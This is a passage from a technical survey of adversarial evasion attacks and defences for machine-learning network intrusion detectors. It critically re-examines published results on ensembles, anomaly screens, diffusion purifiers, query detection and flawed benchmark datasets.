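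None of the attacks targeted an ensemble, although the surrogate was one of the nine voters. An attack computed on all nine voters might succeed more often. The earlier studies Alatawi cites disagree about whether ensembles help. Debicha and colleagues' ensembles reliably beat single models under attack, but Rigaki and Garcia's didn't.

### Attacking models made of trees

Designers often add decision trees to an ensemble because trees have no gradient that an attacker can use. A tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to each flow, such as whether its duration is above 0.6, and gives the same output for every flow with the same results. The gradient is therefore zero between thresholds, as in the earlier rounding example, so FGSM leaves the flow unchanged.

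Knowing the thresholds is enough to attack a tree ensemble. Suppose three single-split trees vote by majority on a flow with the values (0.90, 0.55, 0.52). The first flags it if x₁ is above 0.60, the second if x₂ is above 0.50 and the third if x₃ is above 0.40. To change each tree's vote, an attacker must lower these features by 0.30, 0.05 and 0.12, respectively. Two votes must change, and the second and third need the smallest reductions. Lowering x₂ and x₃ to their thresholds gives the flow (0.90, 0.50, 0.40), which evades detection at an L∞ distance of 0.12 from the original.

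This attack is exact because the first and third trees would still flag the flow after any smaller L∞ change. A real forest has far too many combinations of tree outputs to list by hand, so an exact attack gives the thresholds to an optimisation program. If the program finishes, it returns the smallest change that evades the forest.

An attacker who doesn't know the forest's thresholds can query it instead. ZOO is poorly suited to this because a forest's score rarely changes over the tiny steps that ZOO compares. HopSkipJump needs only labels, so these flat regions hinder it less. When Paya and colleagues used it against single models, including a random forest, the best of them detected only 18% of the malicious flows.

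Transferred attacks can also work on trees. In *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Raj, Bastian and colleagues (2026) compared two neural networks with a random forest on ACI-IoT-2023, a dataset of traffic from connected devices. They attacked each network using its own gradients. To attack the forest, they reused the flows computed on one of the networks, which they call a CNN although it consists of fully connected layers.

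| Attack and budget | CNN | LSTM network | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.1% | 99.4% | 99.98% |
| FGSM, 0.01 | 95.5% | 85.0% | 26.8% |
| PGD, 0.01 | 85.4% | 68.6% | 26.9% |
| PGD, 0.1 | 28.7% | 29.6% | 28.0% |

Raj and colleagues conclude that the hard thresholds of trees make them brittle, and recommend networks like the CNN for hostile environments. With FGSM at 0.01, the CNN used to compute the altered flows was still 95.5% accurate on them, so most of the flows that the forest got wrong did not fool the CNN. The forest's collapse is therefore not an ordinary case of transfer, and its accuracy seems to fall with almost any small shift. Raj and colleagues also advise against using the forest when the data change over time, a condition they tested partly by adding random noise.

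The choice of features may explain some of this. The inputs include a flow identifier, the source port and the time of capture, and the attack could change all three. A forest can reach nearly perfect accuracy by learning when each scripted attack took place, and a small change to the recorded time would then mislead it. An intruder can choose when to attack but can't edit the monitor's clock. Alatawi's undefended forest, trained on NetFlow features, missed about 71% of the altered flows, so trees can also do badly without these inputs.

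Accuracy across twelve classes is only an indirect measure of evasion. A port scan mistaken for a flood counts as an error but still raises an alert, and because Raj and colleagues altered benign flows as well as malicious ones, some errors can be false alarms. The three models are about equally inaccurate at the largest budget, so the recommendation depends on the attacker staying within a small budget.

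Raj and colleagues suggest combining the two networks because they do well on different kinds of traffic, but they didn't build or attack such an ensemble. Their results don't show how it would perform under attack, because each network was tested on flows altered to fool that network, and nobody measured how often the same altered flow fooled both.

### Query attacks on a complete ensemble

An older study, *Tiki-Taka* (Zhang, Costa-Pérez and Patras, 2020), did attack the vote itself. It combined three kinds of neural network trained on CSE-CIC-IDS2018. The system accepts a flow as benign only if all three networks do, so it applies the any-layer rule rather than a majority vote.

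Zhang and colleagues first ran five query attacks on each network and then repeated them on the complete ensemble, using the same 50,000 malicious flows. The attacks received only the ensemble's decisions. The table gives their success rates when the ensemble had to separate benign from malicious traffic and when it had to name one of fifteen classes:

| Attack | Benign or malicious | Fifteen classes |
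|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | 13.9% | 15.0% |
| Opt-Attack | 9.7% | 14.4% |
| HopSkipJump | 12.1% | 13.0% |
| Boundary | 8.0% | 10.0% |
| NES | 11.2% | 14.7% |

Attacks on single networks had succeeded up to 35.7% of the time. The Boundary attack succeeded 20.1% of the time against one network and 8.0% against the ensemble. A longer account of the same work, Zhang, Costa-Pérez and Patras's *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems and Defense Mechanisms*, reports an average drop in success rate of 17.12% in the first task and 9.02% in the second, without specifying whether these are percentage points.

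This is better evidence for voting than a transfer test, because each attack searched for flows that the whole ensemble would accept. However, the test covers only a limited attacker, who could change just 22 features, mostly related to timing, and none by more than 20%. The attacker in the earlier worked example exceeded that limit, evading detection by delaying packets and so raising the duration by 150%.

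The networks were much weaker against an attacker with full access. When Zhang and colleagues allowed changes to more features, an iterative version of FGSM succeeded 91.4% of the time on average against single networks in the first task. They didn't run a gradient attack on the three networks together. They argue that voting blocks such attacks because the vote has no gradient. This is gradient masking, and an attacker can get around it by adding the three networks' losses together and using the gradient of the sum.

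Zhang and colleagues also claim that the ensemble has a lower false-positive rate because it accepts a flow only by consensus. Under the any-layer rule, however, the ensemble's false-positive rate must be at least as high as every member's. Their results after adversarial retraining are consistent with this, with a precision of 0.943 for the ensemble and between 0.953 and 0.968 for the three networks.

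Protection varied greatly by type of traffic. In the fifteen-class task, almost no altered botnet flows got through, but 66% to 68% of altered infiltration flows did. The ensemble labelled 88% of unaltered infiltration flows as benign, so infiltration attackers rarely needed to alter their traffic. The two tests probably counted different flows, since the figure under attack is lower. All three networks missed the same difficult traffic.

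### Combining two ways of training

A defence can also combine methods during training. *A Multi-Model Hybrid Defense Approach Against White-box Adversarial Attacks* (Roshan, 2026) combines adversarial training with Gaussian data augmentation, which adds copies of the training flows with random noise. The adversarial examples are meant to protect against particular attacks, and the noise against changes in any direction.

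| Attack | Accuracy before defence | Accuracy after defence |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 26.49% | 96.57% |
| CW | 49.61% | 89.20% |

These gains are large, but their meaning depends on whether Roshan recomputed the attacks on the defended detector for the second round. Roshan calls the attacks white-box, but the abstract doesn't specify whether they were recomputed. If they weren't, the final column measures only resistance to attacks computed on the undefended detector, as in the test of AR-NIDS.

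The noise settings, from 0.0001 to 0.0009, are also very small. If they are budgets on features scaled from 0 to 1, the largest would let an attacker lengthen a flow by about half a second on a 600-second scale. Resistance to such small changes would be little evidence that the detector can withstand an intruder who can lengthen a flow by a minute. Roshan also describes the attacks as making the detector flag benign traffic, which is the opposite of evasion, so the accuracies can't be converted into an ASR without separate results for benign and malicious flows.

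### Six voters and a tie

Zaman and Shahzad combine voting with two other layers in SHIELD-IDS, which extends the earlier IDS-Anta system. They rescale the features and apply singular value decomposition (SVD), which replaces them with at most 50 weighted combinations. Three layers follow:

- An isolation forest splits the data at random and flags any flow that a few splits can separate from the rest.
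- A median filter replaces each value with the median of that value and its two neighbours in the row.
- Six models vote: a random forest, two boosted-tree models, a support vector machine (SVM), a logistic regression and a neural network.

Zaman and Shahzad write that an attacker has to mislead at least four of the six voters, which is true only if a three-to-three tie counts as malicious. Their formula picks the class with the most votes but doesn't specify how to break a tie. Common software returns the first of the tied classes, which would be benign if benign traffic is labelled 0 and malicious traffic 1.

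If each model misses 20% of attacks and flags 5% of benign flows, with independent errors, the tie rule has a large effect:

| A tie counts as | Attacks missed | Benign flows flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 1.7% | 0.22% |
| Benign | 9.9% | 0.01% |

Three of the six models are built from trees. If ties count as benign, an alteration that fools all three tree models evades the vote, even if the other three models flag the flow.

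The median filter is hard to justify. In a photograph, neighbouring pixels usually show the same object, so a pixel that differs sharply from both neighbours is probably noise. Neighbouring columns of a flow record are not related in this way. After SVD, the columns are sorted by how much of the variation each captures, and neighbouring columns are uncorrelated. If a row begins (6.0, −1.0, 2.0, 0.5), the filter replaces the second value with the third, 2.0, and the third with the fourth, 0.5, even though each column measures something different.

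When three unrelated values have a similar spread, the middle column keeps its own value only a third of the time. The filter therefore distorts ordinary flows as well as altered ones, and the six models were trained on unfiltered values. Zaman and Shahzad expect the filter to remove isolated spikes left by FGSM, but FGSM moves every value by the same amount and so leaves none.

Zaman and Shahzad computed FGSM on the neural network and ZOO on the random forest, then sent the altered flows through all three layers, so neither attack targeted the complete system. When an attack targets one of the six voters, the other five have a good chance of outvoting that voter. ZOO is also a weak choice against a forest. Zaman and Shahzad leave attacks designed for SHIELD-IDS to future work.

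### Rebuilding the SHIELD-IDS results

SHIELD-IDS raised accuracy on CIC-IDS-2017 to 84.5%, from 72.0% for the undefended neural network, a gain of 12.5 percentage points. Zaman and Shahzad report the gain as 17.4 percentage points, but 17.4% is the relative gain (12.5 divided by 72.0). In the same table, two undefended single models scored higher than SHIELD-IDS, logistic regression with 86.0% and the SVM with 86.5%.

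The SVM's other scores raise a more serious problem. Recall equals accuracy in every row of the table, which is what happens when software averages the scores of the classes weighted by their size. Suppose a detector gives every flow the same label and that class makes up a share s of the test set. Its accuracy is s, its weighted precision is s², and its weighted F1 is

s · 2s / (1 + s)

With s = 0.865, the precision is 0.7482 and the F1 is 0.8024. These match the SVM's reported scores exactly, so the SVM apparently gave every flow the same label.

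This makes it possible to reconstruct the rest of the table. All the accuracies are multiples of 0.005, which fits a test set of 200 flows, with 173 in the larger class and 27 in the smaller. For each row, the accuracy gives the total number of correct labels, and the precision and F1 show how they divide between the classes. The undefended neural network has 144 correct labels. If 133 are in the larger class and 11 in the smaller, it must have labelled 149 flows as the larger class and 51 as the smaller, and its weighted precision is

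0.865 · 133/149 + 0.135 · 11/51 = 0.8012

The weighted F1 comes to 0.7526. Both match the reported figures. The same method reproduces the precision and F1 of all seven rows to four decimal places:

| Configuration | Accuracy | Flows labelled as the larger class | Larger class correct, of 173 | Smaller class correct, of 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 72.0% | 149 | 133 | 11 |
| Random forest | 79.5% | 174 | 153 | 6 |
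| Random forest with median filter | 82.0% | 187 | 162 | 2 |
| Six-model vote | 83.0% | 191 | 165 | 1 |
| SHIELD-IDS, all layers | 84.5% | 196 | 169 | 0 |
| Logistic regression | 86.0% | 199 | 172 | 0 |
| SVM | 86.5% | 200 | 173 | 0 |

These counts are a reconstruction, not published data. A larger test set with the same proportions would fit equally well. Zaman and Shahzad don't state which class is the smaller one.

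If the smaller class is malicious, the undefended neural network caught 11 of 27 attacks, while the full defence caught none and flagged four flows, all benign. If the smaller class is benign, the full defence caught 169 of 173 attacks but also flagged all 27 benign flows. In both cases, the full defence has a balanced accuracy of 0.49, slightly worse than guessing, compared with 0.59 for the undefended network.

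Accuracy rises down the table with the number of flows labelled as the larger class, so the apparent gain from each layer comes from giving more flows that label. On this reconstruction, the defence made the system worse at telling the two classes apart.

The altered test set also has a different class balance from the clean one. On clean traffic, the SVM has an accuracy of 0.9382, a precision of 0.9451 and a recall of 0.9650. For every 100 flows in the class for which precision and recall were calculated, it missed 3.5 and wrongly added 5.6, a total of 9.1 errors. Errors make up 6.18% of all flows, so there are about 147 flows for every 100 in that class, or a share of 68%. Altering malicious flows doesn't change how many there are, so the larger class should not have grown from 68% to 86.5%. The drop in accuracy from the clean set to the altered one therefore reflects both the attack and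 a change in the test data.

The clean results contain another contradiction. Zaman and Shahzad credit IDS-Anta with perfect precision and recall but an accuracy of 99.58%. A detector with perfect precision and recall makes no errors, so the scores can't all come from the same test.

On the 2018 dataset, SHIELD-IDS was 89.5% accurate under attack, while several undefended models reached 94.0%. Zaman and Shahzad attribute the lower accuracy to the isolation forest, which flags some legitimate traffic, and argue that fewer missed attacks make up for it. They don't report how many attacks SHIELD-IDS or the undefended models missed. The undefended models may have had exactly the same accuracy because each gave every flow the same label, as the SVM seems to have done on the 2017 data. The code is public, so anyone can check this by running it and counting the errors in each class.

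## Detecting or cleaning altered inputs

SHIELD-IDS puts an isolation forest and a median filter in front of its six voters. Many layered systems have a similar stage that acts on a flow before or alongside the classifier. A screen scores how likely the flow is to have been altered and flags it if the score passes a threshold. A purifier changes the flow to undo any alteration, and the classifier then classifies the result.

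Designers usually set a screen's threshold from the scores of clean flows. The layers differ in what they measure and in how an attack can get past them:

| Layer | Input | Score | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | Features or packet timings | Reconstruction error | The altered flow is easy to reconstruct |
| Distance from benign traffic | Features or a network's hidden outputs | Distance from benign flows, or their density nearby | The altered flow imitates common traffic |
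| Local intrinsic dimensionality | A network's hidden outputs | Spread of the distances to neighbouring flows | The altered flow has close neighbours |
| Disagreement with the data | Features and the classifier's label | Mismatch between the label and the nearest cluster | The change is large enough to leave the malicious cluster |
| Diffusion purifier | Features | None; the designer sets a noise level instead of a threshold | The cleaned flow still looks benign |
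| Query detector | Recent flows from one source | Similarity to earlier flows | The attacker sends few or dissimilar queries |

### Unaltered attacks are already unusual

Most methods for detecting or cleaning altered inputs come from image recognition, where the unaltered inputs are ordinary pictures. Malicious traffic, however, is often unusual even before anyone alters it. A detector trained on benign flows may therefore flag an altered port scan simply because it is a port scan. A test that uses only benign flows and altered malicious flows can't show whether the detector is responding to the alteration or to the attack itself.

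The control is to compare scores on three groups: benign flows, unaltered malicious flows, and altered versions of the same malicious flows. Two hypothetical screens show why the middle group matters:

| Flows | Flagged by screen A | Flagged by screen B |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | 5% | 5% |
| Malicious, unaltered | 94% | 6% |
| Malicious, altered | 95% | 95% |

Screen A detects attacks, whereas screen B detects alterations, and their results differ only in the middle row. Screen A could still be useful as a second intrusion detector, which is how Soltani and colleagues use their autoencoder. But its 95% result does not show that it detects tampering, and an attacker who makes the flow look more benign may lower its score.

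Some tests pool benign and unaltered malicious flows as "clean", which only partly controls for whether a screen detects alterations or just attacks. If a screen flags 5% of the pool and half the pool is malicious, it flags at most 10% of the unaltered attacks, so it must mostly detect alterations. If only 5% of the pool is malicious, a screen that flags every unaltered attack could produce the same result.

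The altered group should also contain only flows that evade the classifier, because a screen adds nothing by catching a flow that the classifier still flags.

### Reconstruction error

Bunzel and Siwakoti (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, built two detectors for an attack called PANDA. PANDA turns 235 packets into a square image, with one row of 235 bits per packet, and applies FGSM to the 32 columns that encode the gaps between packets. The target is an autoencoder trained on benign images, which flags traffic it reconstructs badly.

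One screen measures where the reconstruction error falls:

S = error in the 32 timing columns / error in all 235 columns

The screen flags an image if S is at least 0.160. If the error were spread evenly, S would be 32/235, or 0.136. The screen caught 38,947 of 39,058 altered images and flagged 2 of 39,058 clean ones. But on one device, a smart bulb, it caught 28% of altered port scans and 24% of altered service probes.

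These altered images may be far easier to detect than altered traffic. The original bits are 0 or 1, and the attack uses a budget of 0.5, so by the published formula every bit it changes becomes 0.5, a value no bit in a real packet can have. A rule that flags any timing bit other than 0 or 1 would catch every altered image without an autoencoder.

The other screen uses a small autoencoder that reads only the timing bits. Bunzel and Siwakoti tested it on altered traffic saved as packets and read back. Saving rounds each gap to a whole microsecond and keeps the timestamps in order. This undoes much of the alteration, and the target's score returns almost to its original malicious value. The screen still flagged 1,323 of 1,342 altered windows and only one of 1,342 clean ones.

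If the saved traffic has nearly its original score, the target should catch most of it unaided. It is also unclear whether the screen detects traces of the alteration or the unusual timing of the attacks. The equal numbers of clean and altered windows suggest that the clean ones are the unaltered originals, which would be evidence that the screen detects traces. However, Bunzel and Siwakoti define the true-negative rate in terms of benign windows and don't give separate rates for benign and unaltered malicious traffic.

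For the other screen, the mean S depends on the type of traffic. Clean camera traffic averages about 0.037. Unaltered ARP spoofing, in which one machine impersonates another on the local network, already averages about 0.12, and altering it raises the mean only to 0.19.

The strongest attack in the study is single-step FGSM by an attacker who doesn't know about the screens. An informed attacker could lower S by adding error outside the timing columns. If 19 of 100 units of error are in those columns, adding 20 units elsewhere reduces S from 0.19 to 0.158, just below the threshold. But the extra error also makes the target more likely to flag the traffic. Testing an attack on both layers together would measure how much protection this trade-off gives. Bunzel and Siwakoti leave adaptive attacks to future work.

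D'Angelo, Ficco and Palmieri (2026), in *Inter-layer autoencoder for mitigating evasion attacks against network intrusion detection systems*, describe an autoencoder defence that needs no prior knowledge of the attack and can be added to any neural classifier without retraining it. They trained a target classifier on UNSW-NB15 and derived altered samples meant to preserve the attacks' function. The defence recognised all of these samples.

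The abstract limits this result to the study's threat model and functionality constraints. It doesn't give a false-positive rate, name the attacks or specify whether any targeted the autoencoder as well as the classifier. The perfect score therefore justifies running the three-group comparison and a joint attack, but not yet relying on the defence.

### Distance, density and dimension

A screen can also measure how far a flow lies from known traffic. The anomaly signal in AMDS's suspicion score measures this distance directly from the features. Artifact, a 2017 detector by Feinman and colleagues, uses the outputs of a network's last hidden layer. It estimates how densely training examples cluster around the input there, and uses dropout to measure the network's uncertainty. A logistic regression combines the two signals. Training the regression requires many adversarial examples, so the screen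 may learn the traces of particular attacks.

Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) measures how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance from an input. The standard estimate uses the distances r₁ to r_k to the k nearest reference examples, where r_k is the largest:

LID = −1 / [ (1/k) · Σ ln(rᵢ / r_k) ]

Neighbours at distances of 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 and 1.00 give a local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) of 1.7, while neighbours at 0.80, 0.90, 0.95 and 1.00 give 10.5. A high value means the input has no close neighbours and its nearest ones are all about equally far away. Designers expect this pattern in inputs that an adversarial attack has pushed away from real data, but a rare, unaltered intrusion could also show it.

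In *A Simple Framework to Enhance the Adversarial Robustness*, Yuan, Han and colleagues (2023) used local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) in a three-part system. A deep neural network classifies each flow, and a screen computes LID from the network's hidden outputs. The system keeps the network's classification unless the screen flags the flow. A second classifier labels flagged flows using label spreading, which bases each label on the surrounding examples and gives closer ones more weight.

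An attacker can also alter benign flows so that the system flags them, overwhelming the operator with false alarms. Yuan and colleagues therefore argue that the operator needs to know not only that a flow has been altered but also whether it is malicious, which the second classifier determines.

The tests used four white-box attacks computed on the deep network. In the worst case, the network's accuracy fell to 17.9%, while the complete system stayed above 70% in similar conditions and reached 90% in some. On clean traffic it was over 90% accurate. These figures combine errors on benign and malicious flows, so they don't give an attack success rate.

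The routing also gives an informed attacker two ways to evade detection. The attacker can fool the deep network while keeping LID low, or let the screen flag the flow and fool only label spreading. An attack computed only on the deep network doesn't search for the second option, so the 70% is not a worst case. Raising an alert for every flagged flow would block that option, but it would bring back the false alarms that Yuan and colleagues wanted to avoid.

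### When the classifier disagrees with the data

Wang, Chen and colleagues combine two checks in *MANDA* (preliminary version 2021). They assume that flows of each class lie in a cluster, or manifold, that occupies a small part of the feature space. An attacker can't move a malicious flow far from its cluster without breaking the attack. One check therefore flags possible tampering when the classifier labels a flow benign but the flow lies near the malicious cluster.

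The other check adds small random noise to the input and tests whether the classifier's decision changes. Suppose a detector flags a flow if its single feature exceeds 0.55. With noise of standard deviation 0.05, an altered flow at 0.54 crosses back over the boundary 42% of the time, while a flow at 0.40 crosses it about 0.1% of the time.

MANDA detected 98.41% of flows altered with the CW attack on NSL-KDD and 98.50% on a CIC dataset, both at a false-positive rate of 5%. That rate was measured on unaltered flows, both benign and malicious. If the two kinds were about equally common, MANDA flagged at most around 10% of the unaltered malicious flows, so it was not just detecting malicious traffic.

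Wang and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the classifier fully but has only black-box access to MANDA. They call CW the most powerful of their attacks, but CW looks for the smallest successful change and so tends to leave flows right beside the decision boundary, where the noise check works best. A larger change, which attackers on a network can often make, can move the flow further into the benign region and away from the malicious cluster, weakening both checks.

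A newer attack gives some idea of how well these older screens hold up. Kumar, Tayeen and colleagues (2026), in *NetDiffuser*, use a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic data step by step. At each step, the attack changes the features that correlate least with the others so as to mislead the classifier, and the diffusion model pulls the record back towards realistic traffic. The table gives each screen's AUC for telling altered flows from clean ones:

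| Screen and dataset | FGSM | NetDiffuser with FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| Artifact, UNSW-NB15 | 0.999 | 0.502 |
| Artifact, CIC-IDS-2017 | 0.990 | 0.525 |
| Artifact, CIC-DDoS2019 | 0.941 | 0.632 |
| MANDA, UNSW-NB15 | 0.918 | 0.758 |
| MANDA, CIC-IDS-2017 | 0.890 | 0.858 |
| MANDA, CIC-DDoS2019 | 0.993 | 0.922 |

Artifact does little better than guessing on two of the datasets. MANDA performs better, but it took 50 minutes to process 2,000 samples, or 1.5 seconds each.

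Part of the fall in AUC may come from attacks that failed. On UNSW-NB15, FGSM reduced the classifier's accuracy from 89% to 16%, whereas NetDiffuser reduced it only to 66%. The classifier therefore still labelled most of NetDiffuser's altered flows correctly, and a screen that misses those flows has not let an evasion through. Recomputing AUC on the successful evasions alone would show how much the screens' ability to detect evasions fell.

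The paper's attack success rate has a related problem, because Kumar and colleagues calculate it from accuracy after MANDA has filtered the traffic. Their headline gain of 29.93 percentage points over earlier attacks comes from a network tested on CIC-DDoS2019 that was 99.82% accurate on clean traffic. NetDiffuser lowered its accuracy only to 97.39%. Filtering with MANDA then lowered it to 64.37%, which gives the reported success rate of 35.51%. Nearly all of the drop came after filtering, so the success rate reflects MANDA's filtering more than evasion.

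The test could also understate what an attacker can do, because NetDiffuser's changes target only the classifier. NetDiffuser keeps flows realistic as a general precaution and does not search for flows that MANDA accepts. Carlini and Wagner attacked image detectors in 2017 and concluded that properties thought to be intrinsic to adversarial examples are not. NetDiffuser supports the same conclusion for traffic records, at least for the properties that Artifact measures.

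### Cleaning the input with a diffusion model

Merzouk, Beurier and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification for Intrusion Detection*, use a diffusion model on the defender's side. The purifier mixes a flow's features x with random noise n,

x_t = √a · x + √(1 − a) · n

where a starts at 1 and falls with each step t. A neural network then removes the noise one step at a time. The noise is meant to drown out the alteration, and since the network has learned from unaltered data, it should rebuild a flow without it. Too little noise leaves the alteration in place, and too much destroys the information that the classifier needs.

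On UNSW-NB15, an FGSM attack with a budget of 0.03 reduced a classifier's accuracy from 86% to 2%. A purifier that applied 44 steps of noise and cleaning raised accuracy on the altered flows to 78%. It also lowered accuracy on unaltered flows to 80%, because it changes every flow.

The same approach worked against four other attacks. Accuracy after purification ranged from 73.9% for CW to 81.3% for DeepFool on UNSW-NB15, and from 75.8% to 80.4% on NSL-KDD. CW was the hardest to clean. Each accuracy is the best over all noise levels, with the level chosen separately for each attack by checking accuracy on the altered flows. CW needed only 17 steps on UNSW-NB15, far fewer than FGSM, but an operator doesn't know which attack is coming and has to choose one setting for all of them.

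Merzouk and colleagues found that larger attack budgets needed more noise, so an attacker who exceeds the expected budget can leave the purifier poorly tuned. They also suggest that the best amount of noise is close to the attack's budget, because the best variance in their tests was near 0.03, but a variance is not comparable to a distance. With a thousand-step model on UNSW-NB15, the best variance was 0.025, a standard deviation of 0.16, which is about five times the FGSM change.

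Merzouk and colleagues computed their attacks on the classifier alone. An adaptive attacker would also run each candidate flow through the purifier and average the gradients over the purifier's random noise. They cite DiffAttack, an attack on diffusion purifiers, and plan to adapt their defence to new attacks. Until someone runs such a test on traffic, the 78% result has been shown only for attackers who don't know that the purifier exists.

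Unlike screening, purification can also change a flow's apparent class, because it rebuilds the flow to resemble the training data without ensuring that the class is preserved. A malicious flow altered to look mostly benign may come out looking fully benign. The three-group comparison applies here too, using the classifier's decisions after purification. The share of unaltered malicious flows that the classifier detects before purification but misses afterwards would show how often the purifier hides attacks by itself.

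### Why strong detection claims imply more than they seem to

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that detecting altered inputs and classifying them correctly are closely linked tasks, even though detection seems easier because the system only has to refuse an answer. He treats the classifier and its detector as one system that either labels an input or rejects it. The system is robust for an input x within a distance ε if it labels x correctly and, for every altered input within ε of x, either rejects it or labels it correctly.

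Such a system can be turned into a classifier that never rejects anything and is robust within ε/2. Suppose an attacker moves x by at most ε/2 to a new point x̂. The new classifier works as follows:

1. Run the original system on x̂. If it gives a label, return that label.
2. If it rejects x̂, search all inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that it accepts.
3. Return the label of the input found.

The search always succeeds because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the system accepts x. The search may find a different input x′, but x′ and x are each within ε/2 of x̂, so they are at most ε apart. The original system is robust over that whole distance, so any label it gives to x′ is correct. The budget halves because the attacker and the search can each move the input by up to ε/2.

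Nobody knows how to carry out the search efficiently for a neural network, so the result doesn't provide a practical classifier. It is still informative because the new classifier needs no extra training data, and Tramèr points to evidence that robust classifiers are limited by data rather than computation. If a detection claim implies a classifier far better than any known one, the detector was probably tested against weak attacks, though the claim could be a breakthrough.

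Tramèr applied this check to 14 published image detectors, and the claims for 12 implied classifiers far more robust than any that existed at the time. One detector claimed 75% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 within an L2 distance of 2.9, while the best classifier reached 30% within half that distance. Most of the 14 had been tested only against fixed attacks that were not adapted to the detector.

The same check can be applied to traffic screens. Robust accuracy is at least

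1 − (false-positive rate + share of altered inputs missed + error on clean inputs)

Claiming that a screen flags 5% of clean flows and misses 2% of altered ones, when the classifier behind it has a 5% error rate, amounts to claiming at least 88% robust accuracy. Readers can compare that figure with the accuracy of the best classifiers when attacked with half the perturbation budget. On UNSW-NB15, for instance, Nasir and colleagues' adversarially trained network was 33% accurate under PGD, though the attack budget is not directly comparable with those in other studies.

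An intrusion detector doesn't need the search in Tramèr's construction if evasion is the only concern. If the operator treats every rejected flow as malicious, the classifier and screen together form a classifier that catches altered attacks within the full budget ε. A claim of near-perfect detection is therefore also a claim of near-perfect robustness to evasion. The construction matters more when the operator can't treat every rejected flow as malicious, as in the system of Yuan and colleagues, where attackers may also alter benign flows.

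The proof holds for any distance that is the same in both directions and obeys the triangle inequality. An attacker's changes to real traffic may not fit such a distance. Suppose the attacker can delay packets but can't speed them up, and stretches a flow from 120 to 200 seconds. To be sure of finding the original, the search has to include shorter flows, and it might find one of 100 seconds that the system accepts as benign. The attacker couldn't have produced that flow from the original, so robustness to delays doesn't guarantee that its label is right. The reduction therefore applies to feature-space claims with an ordinary distance limit, but not automatically to claims about packets.

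### Detecting a search in progress

All the screens above judge one flow at a time, whereas a query detector looks for the many slightly different flows that an attack such as HopSkipJump sends while it searches for an evasion. A simple version stores recent flows from each source and measures how close each new flow is to its nearest stored neighbours. It raises an alert if a source sends an unusual number of near-copies.

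Counting similar flows over time can expose an attack even when no individual flow looks suspicious, and it can make the attacker's search much slower. Estimating one full gradient with ZOO takes 80 queries for a record with 40 features, and the query attack in the phantom state experiments used 29,120 queries. At a limit of 20 similar flows an hour, for example, the single gradient would take 4 hours and the full attack about two months.

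An attacker can try to evade a query detector by spreading queries over many machines, waiting until the detector has discarded old flows, or making larger changes between attempts. The similarity threshold is also hard to set because ordinary network traffic is repetitive. For example, a device that checks for updates every minute produces near-identical flows all day. Floods and password-guessing runs also produce near-identical flows, even when the attacker isn't searching for an evasion. Tests therefore also need unaltered malicious traffic, or recognising a flood could be mistaken for detecting a search for an evasion.

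Query detection is most relevant where the attacker can see the system's decisions, for example because it blocks connections that it considers malicious.

A transfer attack avoids the detector because the attacker searches on a surrogate and sends the target only the finished flow. Blocking queries can still help by forcing attackers to rely on a surrogate, but how much depends on how well attacks on that surrogate transfer to the complete system.

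## Datasets, class balance and false alarms

Even a well-designed attack can give a misleading result if the data are faulty. The detector may catch altered flows because of a quirk of the test network, or a defence may lower the attack success rate (ASR) only by flagging more traffic of every kind.

### Flows that contain no attack

In *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*, Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen (2021) examined the packets behind CIC-IDS-2017 and the program that grouped them into flows. A TCP connection closes only after both sides have sent a packet marked FIN. The program ended each flow at the first FIN, so the few remaining packets became a second flow with the same label. These fragments, which Engelen and colleagues call TCP appendices, make up 25.9% of the dataset.

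The labels had a separate problem. They depended only on a flow's addresses and time, so a connection counted as an attack even if the attack tool opened it and then sent nothing. Engelen and colleagues rejoined the split connections and then moved the empty ones to a new "attempted" category:

| Class | Original flows | Connections rejoined | Empty attempts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoS Hulk, a web flood | 230,124 | 159,048 | 158,469 |
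| FTP password guessing | 7,934 | 3,984 | 3,973 |
| Botnet | 1,956 | 2,208 | 738 |
| Web password guessing | 1,507 | 1,365 | 151 |
| Cross-site scripting | 652 | 679 | 27 |

Their table also gives a total of 447,362 attempted flows, which seems to be a mistake. That figure exactly matches the number of benign flows that disappeared in the previous step, while the changes in the attack classes add up to only 9,103.

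A random forest had an overall accuracy of 0.99 on all three versions of the dataset, which hid large differences between classes. Its recall on botnet traffic was 45% on the original version and 99% on the final one. On the original version, it had learned to recognise the reset packets of failed connections instead of botnet activity. Part of the improvement came from no longer counting those failed connections as attacks.

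Fragments can distort a robustness test in either direction. About half of the original FTP password-guessing flows are fragments. If a defence catches every altered fragment but only half of the altered real flows, its attack success rate is about 25%, although half of the real attacks get through. If it misses the fragments and catches the real flows, it looks much worse than it is.

Liu, Engelen and colleagues (2022), in *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets*, found further errors in CIC-IDS-2017 and its larger successor, CSE-CIC-IDS2018. The errors affect the attacks, features, labels and documentation. One capture file in the 2018 data contains traffic from the previous day, which duplicates flows.

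The labels in the 2018 infiltration class are especially unreliable. *Bad Design Smells in Benchmark NIDS Datasets* (Flood, Engelen and colleagues, 2024) reports that whole stages of the attack are labelled benign and that the class contains duplicated benign flows labelled malicious. In this class, 65% of flows have a different label from most of the four flows most similar to them. These labelling problems may partly explain why Zhang and colleagues' ensemble accepted 88% of unaltered infiltration flows as benign.

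### Attacks that one feature gives away

A dataset with correct labels can still be a poor test if its attacks are too easy to detect. Flood and colleagues looked for design choices that cause this problem in seven datasets, examining more than 65 attack classes. In one check, they trained a random forest on a single feature at a time and recorded the best F1 for each class. One feature was enough for an F1 of at least 0.96 on nine of the twelve CIC-IDS-2017 classes they could score.

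The web floods in that dataset, for example, all request the same page, so the server's replies are nearly always the same size. In 97% of the flood flows, the total reply size is within 1% of 11,595 bytes, a value that never occurs in benign traffic. LUCID, a neural network that uses 100 values per flow, has an F1 of 0.997 on these attacks. Flood and colleagues got the same score from a random forest with three features.

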